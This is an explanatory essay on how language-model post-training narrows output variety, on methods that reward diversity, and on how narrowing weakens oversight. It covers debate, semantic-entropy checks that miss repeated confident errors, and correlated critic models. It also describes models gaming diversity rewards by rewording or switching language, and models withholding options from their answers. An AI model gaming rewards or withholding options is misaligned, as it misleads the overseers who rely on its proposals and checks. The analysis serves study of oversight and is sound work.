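The averages in the paper's table imply higher shares for some tasks: 91 to 95 percent for IFEval and 62 to 65 percent for MBPP, depending on the line. The published shares may have been calculated differently, for example problem by problem. Either way, programming lost more variety in mistakes than instruction following did, and a substantial part of the loss in math was real narrowing. The comparison is rough because each model is measured only on problems it solves at least twice in 16 attempts, and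 fewer problems qualify for the base model.

The models could still solve problems despite the narrowing. Within 16 attempts, nearly every version solved 94 to 97 percent of the GSM8K problems, and on a harder set of geometry problems the Think model solved 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for the base model. But taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Think model's accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 24 for the base model. The Think model had little room to improve, but its 16 answers also provided almost no independent evidence.

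Variety fell most on questions that may not have a single correct answer. On PRISM, which includes questions about contested values, semantic variety fell by 78 percent in both the Think and Instruct lines. Someone who asks such a question several times might conclude that only one reasonable view exists.

But the embeddings may exaggerate this loss. Karouzos and colleagues also used a model that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another. On their scale, a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. The Think model's score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04, so its answers still contradicted one another about as much as the base model's. The Instruct model's score fell to 0.95. A high score could reflect either a range of reasonable positions or plain inconsistency, but the results show that answers with similar embeddings can express different opinions. Schaeffer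 and colleagues' river and thief metaphors illustrate the same weakness of embeddings. A uniform style learned during SFT could make the embeddings of answers more alike even if the ideas had not changed.

### Turning off the written reasoning

The Think model's written reasoning might make its answers more alike, since sixteen different first thoughts could all lead to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues supplied an empty reasoning trace, so that the model had to answer immediately. They conclude that this did not restore any variety and that the narrowing lies in the model's parameters.

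On most tasks, their figures support this. Removing the reasoning on GSM8K barely changed variety (0.051 with it, 0.052 without), although accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. On HumanEval, however, variety fell by half. The GSM8K result also answers a possible objection to the main comparison, which counted the base model's working towards its variety but removed the Think model's working along with its trace. If that difference explained the gap in variety between the two models, the Think model should have looked more varied when it had no trace to remove.

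Summaries were an exception. Turning off the Think model's reasoning doubled variety on Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and roughly doubled it on two sets of news articles. But quality dropped sharply. A judge model preferred the Think model's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries 38 percent of the time with reasoning on and 12.5 percent with it off. Some of the restored variety was probably due to worse summarizing, but the claim that turning off reasoning restores nothing is too strong.

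One failed change also does not show that every change made after training will fail. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors, for instance by telling the model it was a poet known for unexpected imagery. Among the answers that could be classified, the most effective rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the rewordings mostly made the most common idea less dominant.

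### Why the first calculations stayed varied

Zhou and Li seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues. The entropy of Olmo's first calculation hardly changed between training stages on Zhou and Li's six math tests.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 0.447 | 0.781 | 1.189 |
| DPO | 0.508 | 0.784 | 1.269 |
| RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 1.137 |

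Zhou and Li compared later stages with the SFT model, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compared them with the base model. Zhou and Li's table therefore doesn't show any variety lost during SFT. In the Think line, the variety of final answers also changed little after SFT, so the two studies agree on the stages they both cover. The agreement is weaker for the Instruct line, which lost another 28 percent of the base model's variety during DPO and RLVR.

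The studies also measured different parts of the output. In the problem about Henry's cookies, one attempt might work backwards and another might set up an equation. Their first calculations would differ, but both could end with the same short explanation, giving their final answers nearly identical embeddings. Olmo kept both methods through training. It worked backwards in 1 of 64 attempts after SFT, 8 after DPO and 6 after RLVR, and the final model got all 64 right. An earlier paper, *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguished variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward training affect the two differently.

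SFT may therefore have made Olmo's final answers more alike without narrowing the ways it starts a problem. A Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 gives this idea some support. Its first calculations had an entropy of 1.240, compared with 1.063 for the ordinary Qwen base model, so imitating a single teacher does not necessarily narrow a model's first steps. The comparison is inexact, though, because the imitating model started from a version of Qwen specialized in math. Measuring the first calculations of the base model that Ettinger and colleagues released would settle the question for Olmo.

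## Training methods that reward variety

In the three-answer example, ordinary training favours the more common of two correct answers because both earn the same reward and the algorithm samples one more often. Strong optimization does not require either condition. If a developer changes the objective to reward variety, stronger optimization might even widen the range of solutions the policy considers. Researchers have tried changing the reward for single answers, scoring answers in groups, and giving the model several solutions to imitate.

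### Equal probability for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues used their formula for the best policy to work out how much extra reward a rare answer needs to become as likely as a common one. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adds exactly that amount. A developer first sets a threshold for what counts as a good answer. In each batch, MARA finds the good answer z that the reference model is most likely to give. Every good answer y then earns

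R(z) + β × ln(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

and all other answers keep their original reward.

In the three-answer example, A starts at 30 percent and B at 3 percent. With β = 0.1, A's reward is still 1, while B's is 1 + 0.1 × ln(10), or 1.23. The best policy multiplies A's starting probability by e^10 and B's by e^12.3, which is ten times as large and offsets A's higher starting probability. Both end at 50 percent, and mistakes fall to about 0.005 percent. A smaller β gives the same even split with a smaller bonus (0.0023 at β = 0.001), so strong optimization pressure does not have to narrow the best policy.

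A drawback of the even split is that MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, an answer with a reward of 0.9 becomes as likely as one with a reward of 1. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts rather than methods, so if a model can word method A in a hundred ways and method B in only one, the best policy still uses A a hundred times as often.

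GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on the task of outputting either 1 or 2, where ordinary training had nearly always ended with a single number. Many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. The results were less clear for a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters. The average number of functionally distinct answers rose from 3.9 with the ordinary algorithm to 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA, depending on the type of KL penalty, but the embeddings of the answers grew no further apart. GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity "with no loss in quality", although the chat model scored slightly lower on the training reward (15.4 or 15.3, against 15.6). It scored higher on a separate reward model.

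### Higher rewards for rare outcomes

IPS-GRPO, a method from Sinha and colleagues, judges how rare an answer is from the current group of samples rather than from the reference model. It divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose that six of eight samples give A, one gives B and one is wrong. A's share is 6/8, so each A gets a reward of 1/0.75 = 1.33, while B gets 1/0.125 = 8. The table shows the advantages before GRPO rescales them.

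| Answer | Samples | Ordinary reward | Ordinary advantage | Rescaled reward | Rescaled advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6 | 1 | +0.125 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| B | 1 | 1 | +0.125 | 8 | +6 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | −0.875 | 0 | −2 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces A six times and B once. After rescaling, A loses probability even though it is correct, and B gains a lot. In theory, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so A and B end up equally likely. If B's reward were 0.9 instead of 1, B would still get 47 percent of the probability. But the same rule preserves mediocre answers. A hundred outcomes with a reward of 0.1 each would together get five times the probability of two outcomes with a reward of 1 each.

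Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known list of valid hypotheses. Compared with GRPO, it raised the share of valid hypotheses found from 16 to 44 percent for causal graphs, from 32 to 90 percent for three-dimensional structures and from 10 to 61 percent for logical rules. These are the largest gains in coverage that any of these reward changes has produced on language models. The gains depended on group size. With only four samples per group, IPS-GRPO found 18 percent of the causal graphs, barely more than GRPO.

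Small groups limit methods that reward rare answers, because an answer must appear in the sample to be rewarded. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated ordinary GRPO training with two equally good kinds of answer. In 92 percent of 900 runs, one kind became so rare that a group contained fewer than one example on average. Only 2.6 percent of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates.

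IPS-GRPO also needs outcomes that repeat exactly. If all eight answers are essays with different wording, each has a share of 1/8. IPS-GRPO then multiplies every reward by eight, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the change.

### Scoring a set of answers

Another approach is to reward the best of several attempts. The Max@K objective is the average of the highest reward among K samples, which equals pass@k when rewards are 1 or 0. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) credit each sample for how much it raises the best score of a set, compared with sets that leave it out.

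With eight attempts and K = 4, if only one attempt is correct, it gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −0.14. If seven are correct, every set of four contains a success, whether or not it includes a given attempt, so all eight advantages are zero. The model therefore stops training on problems it already solves reliably and concentrates on the hard ones. Compared with an earlier method for the same objective, this method raised pass@256 on five math tests by 5.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model.

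However, Max@K with such rewards treats A and B the same, so it pushes the simplified three-answer policy in the same direction as ordinary training, but at a different speed. It protects the ability to solve rare problems but not the variety of solutions to a problem the model already solves.

Distribution matching gives the policy a target distribution over the whole group of sampled answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called DMPO. Each answer's target share is proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward and α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. DMPO compares these targets with shares calculated from the model's average probability per token, and adds the squared differences to GRPO's usual loss.

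For a group with one A, one B and one mistake, α = 1 gives targets of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If the model's own shares are 0.44, 0.20 and 0.36, the added term mainly raises B's share and lowers the mistake's. On hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, DMPO scored 43.9 percent on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1 percent for GRPO. Exploration is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the measure does not count different solutions.

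Li, Li and colleagues blame collapse on the usual form of the KL divergence, which averages over the trained policy's answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument and proposes penalties that average over the starting model's answers, so that dropping one of them incurs a larger penalty. It reports gains in pass@1 and pass@k on math and database queries. But GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the KL penalty does not by itself make the best policy varied. If the starting model favors A over B by 10 to 1 and both earn equal rewards, the best policy keeps that ratio under either form.

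### Several solutions to imitate

Developers can also vary the answers in the training examples, since supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the mix of answers it is trained on. The training lowers the average of −ln p over the example answers, where p is the probability the model gives each answer. If the examples use two methods equally often, a model that gives the methods probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20. An even split lowers the loss to 0.69, the minimum.

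In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment, the example solutions for each problem came from different opening families, and coverage rose with the number of solutions demonstrated. The table also shows these models' accuracy and compares them with the public GRPO run.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |
| One solution per problem | 0.120 | 0.856 | 0.471 |
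| Two solutions | 0.221 | 0.893 | 0.551 |
| Four solutions | 0.333 | 0.916 | 0.709 |
| Eight solutions | 0.293 | 0.903 | 0.766 |

Variety and accuracy rose together up to four solutions. None of the imitating models matched GRPO on a single attempt, so GRPO is the better choice unless someone can check 256 answers. The variety was also easily lost. When Zhou and Li trained the four-solution model further with GRPO for 500 steps, the entropy of its responses averaged only 0.085 nats over the last 100 steps.

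d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, combine the two kinds of training. Whenever reward training turns up a new kind of correct solution, their method stores one example. It then has the model imitate all the stored examples equally, alongside the usual reward updates. If training has found A 600 times and B six times, the store still contains one of each. B no longer has to appear in the current sample to gain probability.

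They tested this on five kinds of problem, including graph colouring, Countdown and short Python programs. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the main version raised pass@8 by 90 percent relative to a variant of GRPO and nearly doubled the effective number of different solutions. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often training had found them preserved less variety than weighting them equally. However, the method can only replay solutions that the model has found.

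### Different strategies or different wording

Students in Schwartz's experiments varied their key presses only as much as the reward required. Similarly, a language model can earn a reward for variety by changing only the wording of its solutions and keeping the same method.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested for this by grouping correct math solutions by approach. The number of approaches fell after RLVR in every setting, including with methods designed to preserve diversity. One of these, DIVER, kept up the diversity scores it was trained to preserve, but mostly by varying solutions within the same approach.

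*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model under six numbered roles and rewards each answer for its distance from the nearest other answer, as measured by embeddings. An answer can earn this reward without offering a new idea by switching language, rambling or breaking the format, so the method penalizes these tricks. It also rewards distance only when an answer passes a quality test based on the original model's answers. Without the penalty for mixing languages, quality fell in some cases. When diversity was the only reward, the model had the highest diversity scores of any version, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in its roles.

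The full method gave 40 distinct shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with about 18 from the original model. Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named six different books, but four were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, which looks more like variation on the word "night" than a survey of admired books.

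### The cost in accuracy

Li, Galhotra and Cardie compared several methods on six math tests, using two small Qwen models. "Unlikely" gives extra weight to correct answers to which the model assigns low probability, an idea close to MARA's. R1-Zero-Div also encourages diversity among the current samples. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Method | pass@1, 0.5 billion | pass@8, 0.5 billion | pass@1, 1.5 billion | pass@8, 1.5 billion |
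|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 20.9 | 44.2 | 36.7 | 59.9 |
| GRPO | 24.8 | 45.4 | 37.9 | 60.2 |
| Unlikely | 16.4 | 40.9 | 23.8 | 56.5 |
| R1-Zero-Div | 5.3 | 18.9 | 38.5 | 59.1 |

Both models performed worse after training with Unlikely than before. R1-Zero-Div ruined the smaller model but slightly improved the larger one's pass@1, which suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings. Li, Galhotra and Cardie ran these comparisons to promote their own replay method, so they may not have found the best settings for the other methods. The penalty from *The Choice of Divergence* did little harm but did not improve on GRPO, with the smaller model scoring 24.0 and 45.1.

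Their own method samples the starting model 128 times per problem before training and stores a few dissimilar correct solutions. The model trains on a stored solution only when it has become less likely to produce that solution than it was at the start. The smaller model scored 24.9 on pass@1, about the same as with GRPO, and 46.9 on pass@8. These results and those of d'Aliberti and colleagues make replay the most promising way to keep variety without losing accuracy, although both teams tested it only on models with at most 3 billion parameters.

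### What a measure of "different" must capture

All these methods preserve variety only at the level where they define it. In Sinha and colleagues' grid world, the policy trained with IPS-GRPO kept reaching both destinations but settled into a few routes to each. This is a problem for someone who needs another route because the usual one is blocked, though not for someone who only cares where the agent ends up.

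Some newer methods try to define difference by strategy. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) sorts correct solutions to optimization problems into three strategies and gives a larger bonus to the less common ones, regardless of wording. If the bonus is −ln of a strategy's share, and six of seven correct solutions use one strategy, each of those six gets 0.15 and the seventh gets 1.95. *EliteReplay* (2026) compares programs by their syntax trees, which describe how the parts of a program fit together. This ignores superficial changes such as new variable names, but a pointless extra step could still make two programs count as different.

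A measure must also separate variety from accuracy. d'Aliberti and colleagues use the probability that two randomly drawn correct answers are different solutions. For a problem with two correct solutions, A and B, this probability is 0.17 when A is ten times as likely as B and 0.5 when they are equally likely, regardless of how many mistakes the model makes. By this measure, a highly accurate model can still be very narrow. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, solved a set of graph-colouring problems in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same problem gave only 1.16 different colourings on average.

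d'Aliberti and colleagues also checked whether the alternatives were useful. They collected eight answers from a model, removed an option such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left in all five kinds of problem. Rewording cannot pass this test, because two descriptions of the same solution fail together. In the server example, restarting at midnight and restarting at three in the morning both become useless if the server has to stay up all night, while fixing the memory leak still works.

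## Oversight that relies on the model to offer alternatives

Developers can train for variety, but most people who rely on a model have to use it as it is. Suppose a city official asks a model how to stop a low-lying street from flooding. The city could enlarge the drains, build a pumping station, hold back stormwater in a park uphill, fit barriers to individual houses, or buy and demolish the worst-affected houses. The model proposes three plans, all of which enlarge the drains. The official compares them carefully and picks the best, but has chosen only among ways to enlarge the drains.

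The argument for concern has three premises: training narrows the options a model offers, asking for more does not recover the missing ones, and the official cannot supply them either. If all three are true, the official has too few options to choose from, however good their judgment is.

### How short the lists are

Setting exercises is closely parallel to the official's request, because a teacher can set many different good exercises on one topic. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,477 math problems from a school curriculum with problems that six models wrote on the same topics. About 49 percent of the curriculum's problems asked students to compute something, compared with 81 percent of the models' problems. Fewer than 1 percent of the models' problems asked students to analyze someone's reasoning, and fewer than 1 percent asked them to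 connect two representations, such as an equation and a graph.

This comparison does not show that training caused the gap, because it included no base models. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, at successive stages of its training. They asked it to pick options at random with stated probabilities, such as 70 and 30 percent, and measured the share of its picks that would have to change to match the target. This share rose from 24 percent for the base model to 32 percent after SFT, 41 percent after DPO and 44 percent after RLVR. The result adds to the evidence that both imitation and reward can narrow a model's outputs, although picking at random is very different from planning flood defences.

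The first premise is therefore true of many common training recipes, though not of all training. Olmo 3's answers narrowed most on questions about contested values, so the loss of variety may be largest where an official most needs a range of views.

### Why individual scores miss the loss

Developers usually evaluate a model by scoring its answers one at a time. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), for example, describes tests of three models that wrote policy recommendations from evidence. Human judges found most of the recommendations highly relevant, and subject experts rated most of them actionable. Such ratings don't show whether a model offers different kinds of solutions, since three plans for larger drains could all be rated relevant and actionable.

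More accurate scores for individual answers would not show whether a model proposes a variety of plans. If a model gives plan y with probability p(y) and the plan earns a score s(y), the average score is Σ p(y)s(y). A model that always proposes one plan worth 8 points has the same average as a model that proposes five plans equally often, each worth 8 points. The chance that two answers are the same plan is Σ p(y)², which is 1 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. Estimating this chance requires comparing at least two answers to the same question.

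*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Asking for a list

The official could ask the same question again, but repeating a request is an inefficient way to find rare options. If the model proposes the park in 3 percent of its answers, ten separate requests have only a 26 percent chance of producing it. If the official rules out the most common answer, the model may just repeat the next most common one. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent.

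A model asked for one joke about coffee may give the same joke every time, but if it is asked for five at once, its most likely list contains five different jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a prompt that asks for several answers with a probability for each. In creative writing, the prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time.

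They also tested the prompt on versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, from different stages of training. On poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4 percent. After DPO, the model scored 10.8 percent when asked for single poems, less than a quarter of the base model's score, and about 30 percent with the new prompt, about two thirds of the base model's score. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much from the prompt as smaller ones.

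Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. Human raters scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems, the plain list helped much less (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, in the same order). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two kinds of list on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 1,000 answers allowed, GPT-4o found 94 percent of the correct ones when asked for all of them and 92 percent when also asked for probabilities.

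Some models already list alternatives without being asked. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time, and 132 of the replies offered several metaphors instead of one. The replies contained 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in replies that offered several. A reader who saw only the single-metaphor replies would have found 11 comparisons and concluded that the models had far fewer ideas.

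Asking for a list also recovers what a model knows about public opinion. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer 100 survey questions as 100 different people, each described by age, income, party and three other traits. To match the real survey, 46 percent of its answers would have had to change. When they instead asked it once per question to estimate how the public had answered, the figure fell to 22 percent. An official who wants to know how residents might react should therefore ask for the range of reactions, because simulating one resident at a time is likely to understate that range.

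### New wording for the same kind of plan

A longer list can still contain only one kind of plan. Tan and colleagues asked models for 20 math problems at once, either with probabilities or with an instruction to represent "diverse instructional values". The lists from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, were about as varied as the human problems by embedding similarity (0.34 compared with 0.35). But across all the models, 64 percent of the problems still asked for a computation, and the shares that asked students to analyze reasoning or connect representations hardly changed. Most of the variety came from new numbers and wording in familiar exercises.

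This is the strongest evidence for the second premise. A list of 20 flood plans might vary the pipe diameter, contractor and timetable but never include the park. Asking for diversity did not solve the problem in the teaching experiment. Naming the neglected kinds might have worked better, but Tan and colleagues did not test that.

Other results suggest that prompts recover only part of what training removed. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes replacing some of a trained model's layers with those of its pretrained version. The modified model gave a larger number of correct answers to open-ended questions than the original, even when both were asked for a list with probabilities. An official who uses a commercial model cannot make that change. According to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, methods for varying a small set of answers start to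 repeat themselves before users have learned enough to choose.

Software can also select a varied set from many answers. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that favours sets whose members are individually likely and have different embeddings. For two plans with quality weights q₁ and q₂ and cosine similarity s, the chance of selecting the pair is proportional to q₁q₂(1 − s²). If all plans have equal weight, a pair with a similarity of 0.6 is about 6.6 times as likely to be selected as a pair with a similarity of 0.95. The official then doesn't have to read a hundred plans for drains, but the software can select only from what the model has produced. If the park appears once in a thousand answers, a pool of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including it.

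The second premise is too strong. Asking for a list often recovers a good deal of variety, including ideas that single answers rarely contain, but the list may still omit an entire kind of solution.

### Asking for another point of view

The official could instead ask for plans that reflect a particular priority, such as protecting the poorest residents or spending as little as possible. This depends on *steerability*, a model's ability to adopt a perspective on request. A narrow range of default plans matters less if the model can still produce others when asked.

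Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training can damage this ability too. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then tested them on new questions with three kinds of prompt. The first gave only the question, the second told the model to answer from a stated side, and the third asked which answer expressed that side.

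With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. As training continued, they also became worse at following instructions to take the other side and at recognizing which answer belonged to it. RLHF and DPO had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models even less steerable. When steering failed, the models chose the trained side even if the prompt requested the other.

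The multiple-choice results overstate the damage. Some models that no longer chose the other side's answer could still write an argument for it, although this ability also declined with more training. The loss was also easy to reverse. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models whose steerability and recognition had fallen almost to zero and trained them briefly to recognize both sides. Both abilities rose above 90 percent, and the models largely kept their trained default.

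Such a quick recovery suggests that the models had not lost all knowledge of the other side. They may have learned to pick one kind of answer in multiple-choice questions, whatever the question. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial training combines many aims. The experiment shows that strong pressure can weaken a model's response to a request for another view, but not how far this has happened in the models officials use.

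### What four kinds of oversight need

Choosing among plans is only one way to supervise a model, and narrowing affects other methods differently.

| Practice | What it needs from the model | How narrowing can harm it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among proposed plans | Different kinds of plan, without a hint | The best plan may be missing |
| Debate between models | A strong case for each side | One side argues badly, or nobody defends a third option |
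| Checking whether samples disagree | Varied answers when the model is wrong | A repeated mistake looks reliable |
| A second model as critic | Knowledge of what the first model missed | Both models miss the same thing |

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge only has to follow the argument and doesn't need to be able to solve the problem alone.

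Debate depends less on what a model proposes by default than choosing among its proposals does, because someone can assign the sides. If the official tells one model to defend larger drains and the other to defend the park, neither has to come up with the idea of the park. But the second model must still be able to argue for the park well, and that ability declined in Dierking and colleagues' experiment. If the model argues badly, the judge may wrongly conclude that the park is a bad plan.

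Experimenters often fix the two answers in advance, as Akbir Khan and colleagues did in 2024 with questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Such tests can show whether debate helps a judge choose between two answers, but not whether it would bring up a third. If both models favour drains and may choose their own positions, they could debate pipe sizes without mentioning any alternative to drains. The official can reduce this risk by rewarding a debater for showing that a better option is missing, but this only helps if the debater thinks of one.

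### When every sample agrees

Supervisors can also ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested a version called semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and calculates entropy over the groups. If the model is guessing, its answers should fall into several groups.

Suppose the official asks whether the existing drains can carry the water from a severe storm, and the model's most common answer is wrong. The table shows how likely ten independent samples are to all give that answer, and how many samples the official needs for at least an even chance of seeing a different one.

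| Share of samples with the wrong answer | Chance that all ten agree on it | Samples needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.6% | 2 |
| 80% | 11% | 4 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 98% | 82% | 35 |

The wrong answer therefore almost always triggers the warning when its share is 60 percent, but usually doesn't once training raises that share to 98 percent, even though the model hasn't become wrong about anything new.

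Agreement between samples is useful evidence only if it is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. Suppose the model's usual answer is right on 80 percent of questions, and the model gives it in 98 percent of samples when that answer is right and 60 percent when it is wrong. If all ten samples agree, the chance of an error is about 0.2 percent. If the model instead gives its usual answer in 98 percent of samples either way, the chance of an error after ten matching answers is still 20 percent, the same as before sampling.

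*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports many cases of such agreement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs, all ten samples from a trained model fell into one group on 40 percent of 790 questions. Grouping by embeddings raised that figure to 79 percent, so the extent of agreement depends heavily on the measure. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered the 40 percent only to 38.

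On those questions, every answer has a disagreement score of zero, so the method cannot rank them. On a sample of 200 questions, a more careful version of semantic entropy gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one about 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Training accounts for much of the agreement in at least one model. All ten samples fell into one group on 1.0 percent of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5 percent for the trained version. But the figure was 5.5 percent for a trained Llama model and 0.5 percent for a version of Tulu 3, so the problem depends on how developers train the model.

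Entropy within a single answer, which measures uncertainty about individual tokens, can still help when the samples agree. On questions where all ten samples agreed, Liu found that a wrong answer had higher token uncertainty than a right one about 60 percent of the time. This signal is weak, but it does not require the model to give a different answer. On grade-school math, where the signal was stronger, accepting only the half of answers with the lowest token uncertainty raised accuracy from 84.4 to 93.2 percent.

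*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake self-consistent if 15 random samples all match the model's wrong top answer. If each sample repeats the mistake with probability 0.98, all 15 will match 74 percent of the time. A supervisor who checks answers by resampling should therefore look closer when the samples disagree, but shouldn't stop checking just because they agree.

### A second model

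A different model might notice what the first one missed, whether it criticizes the first model's plans or proposes its own. The benefit depends on how often the two models miss the same things. If each overlooks the park 30 percent of the time and their lapses are unrelated, both overlook it 9 percent of the time. That figure rises to 24 percent if the second model overlooks the park in 80 percent of the cases where the first does.

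*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this dependence with a score that corrects for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent by chance. If they match on 91 percent, they are halfway from chance to full agreement and score 0.5. The paper refines this basic score so that two models that give different wrong answers to a question do not count as agreeing.

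They then had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 percent, compared with 51 percent for the Llama model).

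Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. All of these models are now old, and the comparison covers mistakes on multiple-choice questions, not options that models failed to offer. Still, the results suggest the official should not assume that a second capable model provides a fully independent check.

Asking several models is still worthwhile, since even partly independent ones can add alternatives. It would be sensible to choose models with different training data and methods, then measure how often the second proposes a kind of plan that the first did not. The gain may be small, since the river metaphors dominated even though the models came from three developers.

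### Whether the missing options are worth having

A shorter list is better for the official if training removed only bad plans, such as paving over the park and draining it into the same street. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* gives an example of helpful narrowing, in which trained models write efficient code more often. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) also warns that variety is a misleading measure when many of the outputs are poor.

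But training also removes options for reasons other than being bad. Zhang and colleagues argue that the people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text. They found that among 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. This preference is not necessarily a mistake, since familiar answers may also be clearer, but it could lower the rating of an unusual plan that is just as good.

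Even a mild preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the reward is the plan's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β then raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β before adjusting for quality. If drains and the park are equally good but the reference model is ten times as likely to propose drains, the best policy is 100 times as likely to propose them when α equals β, and 10,000 times as likely when α is three times β.

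The reply is therefore strongest when a reliable test determines which solutions are good, as when programs are judged by their speed. But flood plans involve cost, fairness, disruption and risk, and the people who rated the model's answers may have weighed these differently from the city's residents.

### What the official can supply

The third premise is also too strong, because the official doesn't need to know the whole missing plan. In the Countdown experiment, asking the model for another method had almost no effect, but giving it a first step often let it finish a solution it no longer started on its own. An official who knows only that the water has to go somewhere could give the model a direction and leave the engineering to it, by asking in turn for plans that hold the water uphill, move it faster, keep it out of houses or move people away from it.

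This works only for kinds of solution that someone can name, and Countdown completions became much less reliable on longer problems. Residents, engineers and other cities can suggest more kinds. It would help the official to collect these suggestions before reading the model's plans, so that the discussion does not start from the model's list.

The official should also be careful about asking the model to judge an outside suggestion. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) had models recommend cars, then compare their own choice with one an online community had listed for the same request, without being told where either came from. Across six models, the community's choice won in only 1.9 to 6.5 percent of cases. The paper warns that this does not show whose advice was better, since a model may simply apply the same preferences both times. If the official suggests the park and the model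 still prefers drains, that second opinion may add little to the first.

### Options left out and options held back

An option can be missing because it never came up in the model's processing, or because it came up and the model left it out of its answer. The official sees the same list either way, but the remedies differ. If the park never came up, a hint may be enough, but a model that left it out may also describe it poorly when asked. Training or instructions may discourage a model from mentioning certain measures, such as demolishing houses, so a model can withhold an option without having a hidden aim.

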